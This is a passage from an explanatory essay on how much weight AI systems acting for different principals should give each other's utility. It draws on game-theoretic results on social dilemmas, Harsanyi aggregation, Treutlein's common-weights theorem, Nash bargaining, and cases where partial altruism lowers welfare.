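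With more players, the fraction of its own reward that each can keep shrinks quickly. Willis and colleagues extend the standard dilemma so that cooperating still costs 1 and produces a total benefit of 3 for the others. The most that each of n players can keep under an equal exchange is then 3/(n + 2), which is 3/5 for three players, 1/4 for ten and about 3% for a hundred. The fraction falls mostly because there are more players to share with. At that maximum, each player keeps three times as much of its own reward as it gives to any one other player, however many players there are.

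Players can keep more if they know who affects whom. Suppose three players sit in a ring, and each one's cooperation gives the whole benefit of 3 to the next. If they exchange shares equally, each can still keep at most 3/5. But if each gives a share only to the player before it, whose cooperation benefits it, a share of 1/4 is enough, so each keeps 3/4. Players can keep 3/4 this way in a ring of any size. For AI systems, this suggests putting weight on the parties that a system's own choices affect, since weight on anyone else does not change those choices. When every player affects all the others equally, directing shares in this way does not let players keep more.

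Equal exchange also doesn't determine which player should do what. In one three-player game that Willis and colleagues describe, total welfare is highest when exactly two players cooperate. If each player keeps 3/5, all three ways of choosing the two cooperators are equilibria, but the exchange gives the players no basis for choosing among them. To make one equilibrium dominant, the players must agree in advance who will defect and then use unequal transfers, with some keeping as little as 3/11.

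### Dilemmas that play out over time

Few real conflicts consist of a single choice between two actions, so researchers also study Markov games, in which players act over many steps and their actions affect the situation they face next. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) took a first step towards extending the selfishness level to these games.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the thresholds by training software agents. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left on a patch and never grow back on a bare one. Agents trained to maximise their own rewards stripped the patches. The researchers then gradually reduced the fraction of reward that each agent kept, until the group did about as well as it ever would. At 33% the agents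 collected an average of 295 apples in total, and at 29% they collected 540. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the fraction had to fall to about 25%.

These figures again make the required altruism look greater than it is, because each agent shared the rest of its reward among six others. At the estimated thresholds, an agent's own apple counted two and a half times as much as another agent's in Commons Harvest, and twice as much in Clean Up. In *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of simulated dilemmas for learning agents, good results also required some exchange of rewards in every environment, though the amount varied.

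Such estimates depend on the training as well as the game. Willis and colleagues used only five training runs for each setting, and deliberately started from agents with selfish habits. Agents that had never met others before could learn to cooperate while slightly more self-interested, but they learned more slowly. In a third game, about eating mushrooms, sharing rewards didn't help because the cooperative choice was already in each agent's own interest over time. The game had looked like a dilemma because agents trained without a gradual introduction to the group failed to discover this. A developer who sees systems behaving selfishly should therefore check whether their interests conflict before trying to make them more altruistic.

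### Too much weight on the other party

In the aquifer game, cooperation stays dominant at every weight above 1/4, even if each system cares only about the other company, because the more generous choice is also better for the two companies together. In games where generosity can reduce the combined benefit, the weight also needs an upper limit. In Almeida's example, two pure altruists each give the other a benefit of 2 when they could keep a benefit of 3. They would stop doing so if their weight on each other fell below 3/5.

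A much smaller excess can be harmful. *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* (Tilley, 1999) gives an example with abstract payoffs, which could arise in the following situation. Two players can each claim or waive a $40 prize. If both claim it, they split it. If only one claims it, that player gets it all. If both waive it, an administrator deducts $2 and splits the rest between them.

| | Player 2 claims | Player 2 waives |
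|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 claims** | 20, 20 | 40, 0 |
| **Player 1 waives** | 0, 40 | 19, 19 |

For selfish players, claiming is dominant, and they get $20 each. If each player instead puts a weight of 0.45 on their own money and 0.55 on the other's, waiving against a player who claims is worth 0.55 × 40 = 22, while claiming is worth only 20. Against a player who waives, waiving is worth 19 and claiming only 0.45 × 40 = 18. Waiving is therefore dominant, and both players get $19. This is worse than the selfish outcome, both in money and by their own generous values. In other games, putting a weight below one half on the other's money can also leave both players worse off than if they were selfish.

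The damage here is necessarily small. Suppose each player received x dollars when both waived the prize. Waiving would be dominant only if x were greater than 40(1 − α), which is 18 at α = 0.55, so at that weight each player always loses less than $2. The loss could be almost $10 at α = 0.75, and almost the whole $20 if the players cared only about each other. In this game, the possible loss grows steadily as α rises above 0.5.

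Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, observe that swapping T and S leaves a game unchanged for the players if the weights on oneself and the other are also swapped. They call the problem that arises when everyone cares only about others the "lovers' dilemma". By this symmetry, players in the prize case with a weight of 0.55 on each other are in the same position as players with a weight of 0.45 on each other in an ordinary dilemma with payoffs of 40, 20, 19 and 0. The thresholds there are 0.5 for greed and 0.475 for fear, so 0.45 is too low.

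Tilley also shows that players who give themselves and the other party exactly equal weight can't face a prisoner's dilemma, though they can still fail to coordinate. In the ordinary dilemma with payoffs of 40, 20, 19 and 0, cooperation is always a best choice only if players give the other party a weight of at least 1/2, whereas claiming in the prize game is always a best choice only if that weight is at most 1/2. A developer who doesn't know which of the two games its systems will face would need to set the weight at exactly 1/2 for it to work in both.

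## Why every system needs the same compromise

A weight of 1/4 is enough in the aquifer game, but a developer usually has to choose one weight for a system that will face many situations. Suppose two AI systems each choose between producing 1 unit of utility for their own principal (keeping) and r units for the other principal (giving), where r is greater than 1. Each principal gets r if both systems give, but only 1 if both keep.

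With a weight of α on the other principal, a system values keeping at 1 − α and giving at αr, whatever the other system does. It therefore keeps whenever

α < 1/(1 + r).

At r = 3 the threshold is 1/4, as in the aquifer game. As r falls towards 1, the threshold rises towards 1/2. So for every α below 1/2, there is some r slightly above 1 at which both systems keep, even though both principals would do better if both gave.

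For example, take α = 0.4 and r = 1.2. Each system values keeping at 0.6 and giving at 0.48, so both keep, and each principal gets 1 instead of the 1.2 it would get if both gave. The next table shows how the systems value the outcomes.

| | System 2 gives | System 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **System 1 gives** | 1.2, 1.2 | 0.88, 1.32 |
| **System 1 keeps** | 1.32, 0.88 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma by the systems' own compromise values as well as by their principals' values. Everybody is worse off than they could have been, though no worse off than with no shared values, since selfish systems would also keep.

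The dilemmas that remain at a high α have the least at stake. At α = 0.4, the systems fail to give only when r is below 1.5. Suppose they face many such choices, with r equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3. Systems with α = 1/4 never give, so they get none of the possible gain. With α = 1/3 they get three quarters of it, with α = 0.4 about 94%, and with α = 0.45 about 99%.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) uses a choice of this kind to argue against "biased" compromise weights, which favour an agent's own values. Two agents may each have to choose between taking x for themselves and giving the other slightly more than x. If both favour themselves even a little, they will pass up some opportunities to give the other more.

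Oesterheld also argues that agents with biased weights could still gain from further trade. Suppose two systems with α = 0.4 make a second compromise by mixing their current goals, v1 and v2, in the same proportions. Each then has a weight of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 on the other principal. Another round using the new weights brings it to 0.4992. The systems can keep gaining from trade until the weight reaches 1/2 and their goals are identical.

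Oesterheld was "moderately confident" that every biased compromise is Pareto suboptimal, but had no formal proof. The keep-or-give choice shows that every biased weight fails in some situation, which is a weaker claim.

### Why the compromise should be a weighted sum

All of this assumes that a compromise is a weighted sum. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, published in 1955, justifies this assumption from two premises. The first is that each party, and the compromise itself, ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The second is that whenever every party ranks one option at least as high as another, so does the compromise. It follows that the compromise must rank options by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, and none of the weights need to be negative.

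*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an intuitive proof that can be illustrated with the two farming companies. Suppose each company may receive a new pump and cares only about its own. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both companies get a pump or neither does. In another, it decides which company gets a pump. Each company has a 50% chance of a pump either way, so both are indifferent between the gambles, and the compromise must be too. If the compromise assigns a value of zero to neither company getting a pump, it must therefore value two pumps at the sum of the values it assigns to each pump alone. When a choice affects only one company, the compromise must rank all gambles as that company does. Its value for the company's results must then be the company's utility multiplied by a fixed number, which is the weight.

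Other ways of combining values can lead to choices that every party rejects. Suppose a fair-minded developer tells a system to maximise the result of whichever company does worse. The system can let both companies overpump, which gives each of them 1, or toss a coin to decide which one overpumps alone. The toss gives each company an even chance of 4 or 0, worth 2 on average, so both would prefer it. But the worse-off company gets 0 however the coin lands, so the system lets both overpump.

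Real AI systems won't satisfy the premises exactly, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that small violations of unanimity still leave a system's goal close to a weighted sum. If a system sometimes ranks an option below another that no party prefers, but never by more than ε on its own scale, its goal is within ε/2 of some weighted sum at every outcome. For example, if ε is 0.1, a weighted sum can describe the system's values to within 0.05.

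Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights. As Oesterheld points out, it even allows an agent to put all the weight on its own values. Two systems that both use α = 0.4 satisfy the theorem but still end up in the dilemma above, because each maximises a different sum.

### Alice, Bob and the price of a unit of utility

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) supplied the missing proof. The proof is easiest to follow with the paper's example, in which Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Either player can spend on Alice's aims or on Bob's. Each unit spent on Alice's aims is worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's aims has diminishing returns, so x units from one player are worth √(2x) to him, and his total is the sum of what he gets from each player.

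Suppose Alice and Bob each have an AI system do their spending. If each system serves only its own principal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

Now suppose a system gives Alice's utility a weight of 1 and Bob's a weight of w. The first bit of utility for Bob takes almost no resource, and each further bit takes more. Once the system has produced y units for him, producing a little more takes y units of resource per unit of utility. The system stops when y reaches w, because beyond that point the resource does more good, by its values, if used for Alice. It has then produced w units for Bob using w²/2 units of resource.

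| Weight on Bob in Alice's system | Weight on Bob in Bob's system | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all | 10 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

With a common weight of 2, each system spends 2 units on Bob and gives him 2 units of utility, so he gets 4 and Alice gets the remaining 11 units. With weights of 1 and 3, the average weight is still 2, but Alice's system spends 0.5 units on Bob and Bob's system spends 4.5. Bob still gets 4, while Alice gets 10, one unit less than before.

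The waste arises because the two systems stop at different rates of exchange between Alice's utility and Bob's. Alice's system stops when another unit for Bob would take 1 unit from Alice, while Bob's system continues until it would take 3. If Alice's system gave up 0.1 more of Alice's utility to help Bob, he would gain about 0.095. If Bob's system gave up 0.2 less of it, he would lose about 0.067. Together, these changes leave Bob slightly better off and Alice better off by 0.1. Similar swaps remain available until both systems stop at the same rate.

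### The general theorem

Treutlein's theorem covers any number of players. Each player has a frontier, which is the set of best combinations of utilities it can produce for everyone. The slope of the frontier is the rate at which the player can exchange one party's utility for another's. A player that maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities picks the point where this rate matches its weights. If two players have different weights, they choose points with different rates, and both can then move along their frontiers in opposite directions so that every party gains.

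The formal proof starts from the fact that every Pareto optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. When utilities are additively separable, each player's contribution must then maximise that same sum on the player's own frontier. If the frontier is smooth, only one set of relative weights can lead a player to choose a given point. So at a Pareto optimal outcome, all players must use the same relative weights.

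Conversely, if all the players use the same positive weights, their best individual contributions add up to the highest possible weighted total. Any change that helped one party without hurting another would raise that total, which is impossible, so the outcome is Pareto optimal.

The theorem doesn't require the parties to have equal weight. Alice and Bob did well when both systems gave Bob twice Alice's weight, and they would also have reached a Pareto optimal outcome if both systems had used a ratio of three to one. Equal weight matters for the two farming companies because their systems' goals are mirror images, which coincide only at α = 1/2.

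### What happens without the assumptions

In the aquifer game, two systems with α = 0.3 have different goals and still reach the best outcome. This is consistent with the theorem because the game's frontiers have sharp corners. With only two choices each, both systems cooperate under any weighting of the two companies between three to one and one to three. Treutlein notes that slightly different weights can be harmless at such corners, and in the aquifer game even quite different weights are harmless.

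But corners tend to disappear when a system faces many choices. If it faces thousands of keep-or-give decisions, each with a different r, its weights set the cutoff in r between keeping and giving, and any change in the weights alters some decision. A weight that suits a single-purpose pump controller may therefore be too low for a general assistant.

Additive separability also matters. Suppose Alice's and Bob's systems contribute to a single project for Bob, so that his returns diminish with their total spending. If the weights on Bob are again 1 and 3, Bob's system spends 4.5 units on the project, and Alice's system has no reason to add more. Alice gets 10.5 and Bob gets 3. This outcome is Pareto optimal despite the different weights, because only the total spending now matters, and changing it would help either Alice or Bob and hurt the other.

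Common weights also guarantee less without separability. The plan with the highest weighted total is still Pareto optimal, but each system may be unable to work out its own part alone. Oesterheld mentions a value system in which proving a certain theorem once has value, but a second proof adds none. Whether a system should work on the proof then depends on what the others are doing, so even systems with identical goals could all start on it or all leave it to the others.

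The first step of the proof needs a further condition. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025), an economics text, states that every Pareto efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities if those utilities are strictly concave, meaning that returns diminish. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes an agent with increasing returns, which values an amount M of matter at M². If M is all the matter available, a guaranteed half is worth M²/4 to this agent, while an even chance of getting everything is worth M²/2. Two such agents would do better to toss a coin for everything than to split it evenly, so the theorem has to allow random choices, as Treutlein's version does. The theorem also assumes that the parties agree about the facts, because if their beliefs differ, even a common set of fixed weights can fall short of Pareto efficiency.

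### From distant civilisations to AI systems

Oesterheld and Treutlein wrote about civilisations so far apart that they can never communicate or affect each other. Some decision theorists hold that deciding to promote the values of distant agents is evidence that agents who reason like you will decide to promote yours. Both papers discuss what compromise such agents should adopt.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks an agent's decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share its values than with those of agents who don't. Such an agent would learn little about its potential trading partners from its own choice, which casts doubt on whether distant agents have any reason to compromise. This doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that players already have weights and derives the result. AI developers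 can put weights into their systems directly, whatever the right theory of decisions is.

The proof doesn't depend on distance either, because it uses only the utilities that each player can produce for the others. Distance does make additive separability more plausible, since what one galaxy does cannot interfere with what another does. Oesterheld considers this assumption a "severe limitation" for agents on Earth, whose actions often affect each other's options. The assumption holds for the charitable funds and the aquifer game, but not for two agents who must agree on a price.

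Researchers have used the same mathematics for AI systems. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) models principals who act through AI agents, and includes a proof that maximising a sum of welfares with positive weights gives a Pareto optimal result. The weights determine which one. In Tomasik's main example, two ideologies race to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. If each side has an equal chance of a total victory worth 100, each can expect 50. If they instead divide the future so that each gets what it cares about most, the deal might be worth 60 to each.

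### How to choose the common weights

Alice and Bob could agree on a range of common weights, but some would leave one of them worse off than no deal. If both systems give equal weight to the two utilities as reported, Alice gets 14 and Bob gets 2, which is less than the 3.16 he gets if everyone acts alone. Both gain only if the weight on Bob's utility is between about 1.58 and 2.24.

Putting the utilities on a common scale before adding them doesn't guarantee that both parties benefit, even though it seems neutral. Range normalisation, for example, counts each party's worst possible outcome as 0 and its best as 1. For Alice and Bob, this implies a weight of about 1.96 on Bob's utility, which happens to benefit both. But in Oesterheld's example of a millionaire and a beggar with different values, equal normalised weights lead the millionaire to spend half of a large fortune on the beggar's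 wishes and get very little in return.

The same thing happens to Alice if Bob has 0.5 units instead of 5. If each acted alone, Alice would get 10 and Bob 1. Range normalisation puts a weight of about 1.92 on Bob, which leaves Alice with 8.16 and Bob with 2.92. The outcome is Pareto optimal, but Alice gets less than she would if each acted alone. A common weight of 0.6 would make both better off than acting alone, giving Alice 10.14 and Bob 1.2.

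Treutlein makes a similar objection to variance normalisation, which rescales each party's utilities to have the same variance across the possible outcomes. Its supporters argue that this gives every party the same voting power. In Treutlein's counterexample, the two players' utilities already have the same variance, so the method just adds them. The total is highest if player 1 gives up 1 so that player 2 gains 3. Player 2 can't repay the favour, so player 1 ends up with −1 instead of the 0 it could have had. The example is a little unfair, because no deal could have helped player 1. But the case of the poorer Bob shows that normalising can leave a party worse off even when a good deal is available.

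Treutlein's alternative is to choose the outcome first and derive the weights from it. The Nash bargaining solution, which Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* in 1950, is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. The product is zero if either party gains nothing, so both must benefit. For Alice and Bob, with their original 10 and 5 units, the product is highest when each spends about 1.85 on Bob. Alice then gets 11.31, a gain of 1.31, and Bob gets 3.84, a gain of 0.68. Both systems need a weight of about 1.92 on Bob to reach this outcome.

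The method also removes the problem of units, because multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten wouldn't change which outcome it selects. Treutlein also considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain, but prefers Nash's, partly because agents who can't communicate are more likely to arrive independently at a solution that follows from a few plausible principles. That would also help AI developers who don't negotiate with each other.

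The Nash solution favours parties that can do well alone. If Bob has only 0.5 units, the solution gives him a weight of about 0.61 instead of 1.92. Tomasik regards this as unavoidable, since a party with more power has less reason to accept a poor deal. The result therefore depends on what everyone expects to happen without an agreement. Treutlein shows that if the parties can choose threats to improve their positions, one of them may end up worse off than if everyone had acted alone. Among three or more parties, a smaller group may also do better by leaving and making a separate compromise.

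The timing of an agreement also matters. In an example from Oesterheld, two agents can each send themselves one portion of cake or send the other 1.2 portions. One gets 2 units of utility from a portion of strawberry cake and 1 from vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. They don't yet know the flavour, and each is equally likely in this illustration. If both keep their portions, each can expect 1.5 units. If they agree in advance to weigh their utilities equally, all the cake will go to whoever prefers the flavour, and each can expect 2.2. But once they know the flavour, the unlucky agent gets nothing and would rather have kept its own portion, worth 1 unit. If they wait until then and choose weights that benefit both, each gives the other 1.2 portions, worth only 1.8 units on average. Agreeing early is better for both on average, but only if they can make the agreement binding.

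Even when several common weights would benefit everyone, the principals prefer different ones. Alice prefers a weight on Bob near 1.58, while Bob prefers one near 2.24. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) identifies situations like this, where players prefer different efficient outcomes, as especially risky for AI systems that act on people's behalf. If each principal insists on their own favourite, they may refuse common weights that would benefit them all and end up with no deal.

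Parties can also fail to reach the same compromise even when they sincerely try. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a reply to Oesterheld published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how people can pick a supposedly impartial rule that suits their own values. People with popular values may favour simple rules that help the majority, while those with unusual values may favour rules that take extra care of minorities. Each side expects the other to adopt its rule, and they end up following different ones.

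Small errors of this kind do little harm in the Alice and Bob example. Suppose Alice's developer chooses a weight of 1.6 for Bob and Bob's developer chooses 2.2. Bob gets 3.8 and Alice gets 11.30. If both had used 1.9, Bob would still have got 3.8 and Alice would have got 11.39. In general, when the weights are w₁ and w₂, Alice loses (w₁ − w₂)²/4 from the disagreement, so halving the gap between the weights cuts her loss to a quarter.

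## When partial sharing does worse than no sharing

The two charitable funds neither gained nor lost from their shared concern for the climate. In other games, partly shared goals lead to worse results than no sharing. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (Corts 2006) uses simple games to show two ways this can happen. First, concern for others can create a coordination problem that selfish players would not face, in which the game has several equilibria and the players may miss the good one. Second, even without a coordination problem, players who care somewhat about others but more about themselves can end up with lower total welfare than selfish players. One party may still be better off when the total is lower, so whether everyone loses has to be checked separately.

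### Students who stop studying

In one of Corts's examples, two students each decide whether to study. The payoffs could describe an exam in which a student who studies alone makes the other look bad.

| | Student 2 studies | Student 2 doesn't study |
|---|---|---|
| **Student 1 studies** | 2, 2 | 2, −4 |
| **Student 1 doesn't study** | −4, 2 | 0, 0 |

A selfish student gets 2 from studying, whatever the other student does, and −4 or 0 from not studying. So both study and get 2 each, the best outcome in the table.

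Now suppose each student weighs both students' payoffs equally (α = 1/2). Each then values an outcome in which only one of them studies at −1, the average of 2 and −4. If both are studying, neither wants to stop. But if neither is studying, neither wants to start, because the one who started would gain 2 and the other would lose 4. Both students not studying is now an equilibrium too, and it gives each student 0 instead of the 2 they would get if both studied. This second equilibrium appears once α reaches 1/3, where a gain of 2 for oneself balances a loss of 4 for the other.

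In another equilibrium, each student studies with probability 1/4 and gets −0.25 on average, which is even worse than not studying.

The students would have to be quite pessimistic about each other to end up in either of the bad equilibria. With equal weights, studying is the better choice for any student who thinks the other is more than 25% likely to study. A single message could be enough to get both to study, though selfish students would study without one.

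Corts also describes two hikers who each have half an antidote. If they are selfish, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Altruism turns it into a coordination problem whose worst case is worse than the outcome of the dilemma. The same can happen in the aquifer game if mutual overpumping does little damage. Suppose each company gets 2.5 when both systems overpump, and the other payoffs are the usual 4, 3 and 0. Selfish systems overpump, and each company gets 2.5. Systems with equal weights prefer to match each other, ideally by both cooperating, which gives each company 3. If they guess wrong and only one cooperates, the companies get 4 and 0, an average of 2.

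### Which games improve

Suppose that in a symmetric game with two choices, mutual cooperation gives each player a higher payoff than mutual defection (R > P). With equal weights, both players value the outcome where only one cooperates at m, the average of their two original payoffs. The new game therefore depends only on how m compares with R and P.

| Game for selfish players | m between P and R | m above R | m below P |
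|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation already dominant | no change | higher total possible, but players must settle who does what | old outcome still best, but players may miss it |
| Prisoner's dilemma | both cooperate | higher total possible, but players must settle who does what | cooperation possible but not certain |
| Chicken | both cooperate | same two equilibria | cannot occur |
| Stag Hunt | both cooperate | cannot occur | same two equilibria |

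The students are in the top right cell, the only one where altruism brings a new risk and no possible benefit. In three other cells, altruism guarantees the best outcome, which selfish players would or might miss. Corts also compares types of game and finds that most of the changes altruism makes are improvements.

The two players do less well with weights below one half, because they no longer agree on the value of every outcome. One can then make a concession that the other exploits.

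### A lower total with only one equilibrium

In Corts's example of this, which involves a stereo and a party, a weight of α = 1/4 lowers the total payoff from 80 to 72. There is only one equilibrium before and after. The two farming companies could suffer the same fall if company 1 had a canal it could open to let water through to company 2.

| | Company 2 draws modestly | Company 2 draws heavily |
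|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 keeps the canal closed** | 40, 40 | 30, 10 |
| **Company 1 opens the canal** | 39, 44 | 22, 50 |

If both systems are selfish, system 1 keeps the canal closed, because opening it leaves company 1 worse off whatever company 2 does. System 2 then draws modestly, because drawing heavily with the canal closed would run company 2's wells dry. Each company gets 40.

At α = 1/4, each system gives its own company's gains and losses three times as much weight as the other company's. If company 2 draws modestly, company 1 loses 1 by opening the canal and company 2 gains 4. If company 2 draws heavily, company 1 loses 8 by opening the canal and company 2 avoids a loss of 40. So system 1 opens the canal in either case. System 2 then draws heavily, because its company gains 6 and company 1 loses 17, which is less than three times 6. The companies end up with 22 and 50, a total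 of 72.

System 1 can foresee all of this and still prefers to open the canal because it cares enough about company 2. System 2 cares just as much about company 1, but not quite enough to stop it from taking advantage.

### When both companies lose

Company 2 gained 10 in the canal example, so the compromise did not hurt everyone. At least one principal does no worse than before in any game like this one, where two players have two choices each, both systems use the same weight of at most 1/2, and both before and after the change there is a single equilibrium without randomising.

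Suppose only one system changes its choice. It does so because the change raises its weighted average of the two principals' utilities, which could not happen if both utilities fell.

If both systems change their choices, we can consider the changes one at a time. Suppose system 1 has a reason to abandon the old equilibrium. It was already doing the best it could for its own company, so it must be moving to help company 2. Because it gives company 2 at most half of the weight, it does this only if company 2 gains more than company 1 loses. System 2 gives company 2 at least half of the weight, so the move also raises system 2's weighted average. System 2 then changes its own choice only if that doesn't lower this average. The average therefore ends up higher than it was at the old equilibrium, which would be impossible if both companies had lost.

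The proof relies on the old outcome no longer being an equilibrium, so it does not cover the students' game, where the old outcome is still an equilibrium and the players lose by failing to choose it. The proof also does not cover weights above 1/2, such as the 0.55 that costs both players a dollar in Tilley's prize game.

It also fails when players have more options. Suppose company 1 can open the canal and draw heavily itself, which is worth doing only to get water before company 2 takes it.

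| | Company 2 draws modestly | Company 2 draws heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Canal closed** | 40, 40 | 30, 10 |
| **Canal open, company 1 draws modestly** | 39, 44 | 22, 50 |
| **Canal open, company 1 draws heavily** | 38, 25 | 28, 33 |

Selfish systems behave as before and get 40 each. At α = 1/4, system 1 again prefers an open canal to a closed one, and system 2 again draws heavily. But system 1 can now recover 6 for its company by drawing heavily too, although company 2 then loses 17. System 1 does so for the same reason system 2 did. The companies end up with 28 and 33, both well below the 40 they would get if their systems shared nothing. This is the only equilibrium, and the systems can find it by ruling out bad choices one after another, as the two service providers did in the quality game.

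The effect of the weight is far from steady:

| Weight on the other company (α) | Possible results without randomising |
|---|---|
| below 0.08 | 40, 40 |
| 0.08 to 0.20 | 40, 40 or 28, 33 |
| 0.20 to 0.26 | 28, 33 |
| 0.26 to 0.50 | 39, 44 |

These payoffs are finely balanced, and both companies are certain to lose only within a narrow range. But a weight of 0.25 would have been enough to solve the original aquifer game, and a developer who chose it for that reason would do serious harm here.

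### Threats that a caring system won't carry out

The analysis so far assumes that the systems meet only once. When they meet repeatedly, even selfish players can cooperate, because each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other defects. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruists have difficulty enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish betrayals. A loving parent, for example, may struggle to make a threat that a child will believe.

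Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, work this out for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0. Halving these gives 5, 3, 1 and 0, the payoffs in the version of the aquifer game where a company has more to gain by overpumping alone. The two companies now play that game every season, with no known last season. Each system uses a strategy called grim trigger, which means it cooperates until someone overpumps and then overpumps forever.

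Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a system gives to next season's results relative to this season's. A selfish system that keeps cooperating gets 3 a season. If it defects, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later season, which is worth the same as getting 5(1 − δ) + δ a season. Cooperation is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more.

A little altruism helps by making overpumping alone less attractive. At α = 0.2 it is worth 4 to a system instead of 5, so the required δ falls to 1/3. But above 0.2 the single-season game becomes Chicken, and the threat to retaliate is no longer credible. A system facing a permanent defector would rather tolerate the overpumping than join in, and the other system overpumps because it knows this.

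The systems don't care enough to cooperate without a threat until α reaches 0.4. Between 0.2 and 0.4, grim trigger fails no matter how patient the systems are. At α = 0.3, if they fall back on the equilibrium in which both randomise, each company gets an average of 2.25, while patient selfish systems could have got 3 each.

A weight in this range removes the fear of cooperating with a defector, so the system's threat is no longer believable, but it leaves the greed that made a threat necessary. No such range exists when the fear threshold is at or above the greed threshold, as in the original aquifer game. For payoffs of 10, 8, 4 and 0, Alger and Weibull find that altruism only ever makes cooperation easier.

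Alger and Weibull study only grim trigger, but a different threat would sustain cooperation in this example. In Chicken, the systems can respond to a betrayal by switching permanently to the equilibrium in which the offender holds back and the victim overpumps. Neither would then want to deviate. At α = 0.3, the offender would get 1.5 a season and the victim 3.5, so the offender has a lot to lose by betraying.

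| Weight on the other company (α) | Lowest δ if both overpump after a betrayal | Lowest δ if the offender gives way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | threat not credible |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | threat not credible |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | threat not credible | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | no threat needed | no threat needed |

If the systems use whichever threat works better at each weight, cooperation gets steadily easier as altruism increases. So the loss in this game comes from using a punishment that suits selfish players. But the alternative requires the systems to agree on who betrayed whom, which mutual overpumping doesn't, because it treats both alike.

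Bernheim and Stark's example of a repeated game is about two people who share consumption goods. If one of them breaks the agreement, they go back to acting separately. Since altruists share quite a lot even when they act separately, this isn't much of a punishment. Altruism also reduces the temptation to break the agreement, but by less than it weakens the punishment. When Alger and Weibull rework the numbers, even a small degree of altruism raises the discount factor needed for cooperation by 40%.

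### Bottles on an island

Povey (2011), in *The socially optimal level of altruism*, examines whether the best possible punishments would solve the problem. In the model, people on an island finish their drinks one at a time. Each can walk to a bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. A thrown bottle lowers the neighbour's payoff by 1, and walking lowers the walker's payoff by a varying amount that is never more than 1, so the island is always better off if people walk. Anyone who throws a bottle can expect later drinkers to aim theirs at the offender's garden.

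Altruism makes people less tempted to throw bottles in the first place, but also less willing to punish those who do. Punishment also hurts altruists less, because they are glad that the punisher was spared a walk.

Suppose the cost of the walk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and people punish only when they would have thrown the bottle anyway. With δ = 0.6, selfish people keep the island clean, but people who value a neighbour's welfare at half their own have no effective threat, so they throw half of all bottles. The island then loses an average of 0.125 per drink, compared with 0.5 if everyone always threw their bottles.

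Harsher punishments, in which people must throw bottles even when they would rather walk, allow cooperation at higher levels of altruism. But Povey proves that there is always some level just short of full altruism at which these fail too. The simpler punishments fail near full altruism because the threat shrinks faster than the temptation. Halving people's remaining selfishness halves the temptation, but it also roughly halves both how often others will punish and how much each punishment hurts, so the threat falls to about a quarter.

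But very little is at stake at that point. Even without any threat, people who value a neighbour's welfare at 95% of their own throw only one bottle in twenty, and only when the walk is nearly as bad for them as the bottle is for the neighbour. In *The Limits to Altruism*, Povey (2014) reports a similar theorem by Bernheim and Stark: as altruism approaches equal weight on everyone, the outcome of a repeated game comes arbitrarily close to the best one. The damage from weakened threats is therefore greatest at intermediate weights.

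Experiments with people support the idea that altruists punish less. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, cite an experiment in which American students could pay to punish those who contributed little to a common fund. Students whose altruism was one standard deviation higher spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment, a small effect. Russian adults who contributed more also punished low contributors less.

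Hwang and Bowles's own model doesn't need repeated play, because it assumes that people resent low contributors and will accept a loss to hurt them, even if this changes nobody's later behaviour. If resentment has strength λ and general altruism has strength a, people escape punishment by contributing at least (λ − a)/(2λ) of the maximum effort. This threshold is one half without altruism, one quarter if altruism is half as strong as resentment, and zero if they are equally strong. Over a middle range of altruism, people contribute exactly enough to escape punishment, so more altruism lowers contributions. Above this range, they contribute more than they need to, and further altruism raises contributions again.

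### The Samaritan's dilemma

An altruist can also be too ready to help. The economist James Buchanan coined the term "Samaritan's dilemma" for situations where generosity weakens the recipient's incentive to look after themselves. Alger and Weibull mention people who save too little for old age because they expect others to support them. Everyone would be better off if the potential helpers could commit to not helping.

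Bernheim and Stark argue that an altruist may do something wasteful in advance to discourage exploitation, and that this waste can leave everyone worse off, not just the altruist. In their example, as Povey describes it, an altruist decides how much to consume, then a selfish partner does the same, and finally the altruist gives the partner whatever the altruist doesn't want. The partner has a reason to overspend, since a poorer partner will receive a larger gift. The altruist therefore overspends first, to leave less to give.

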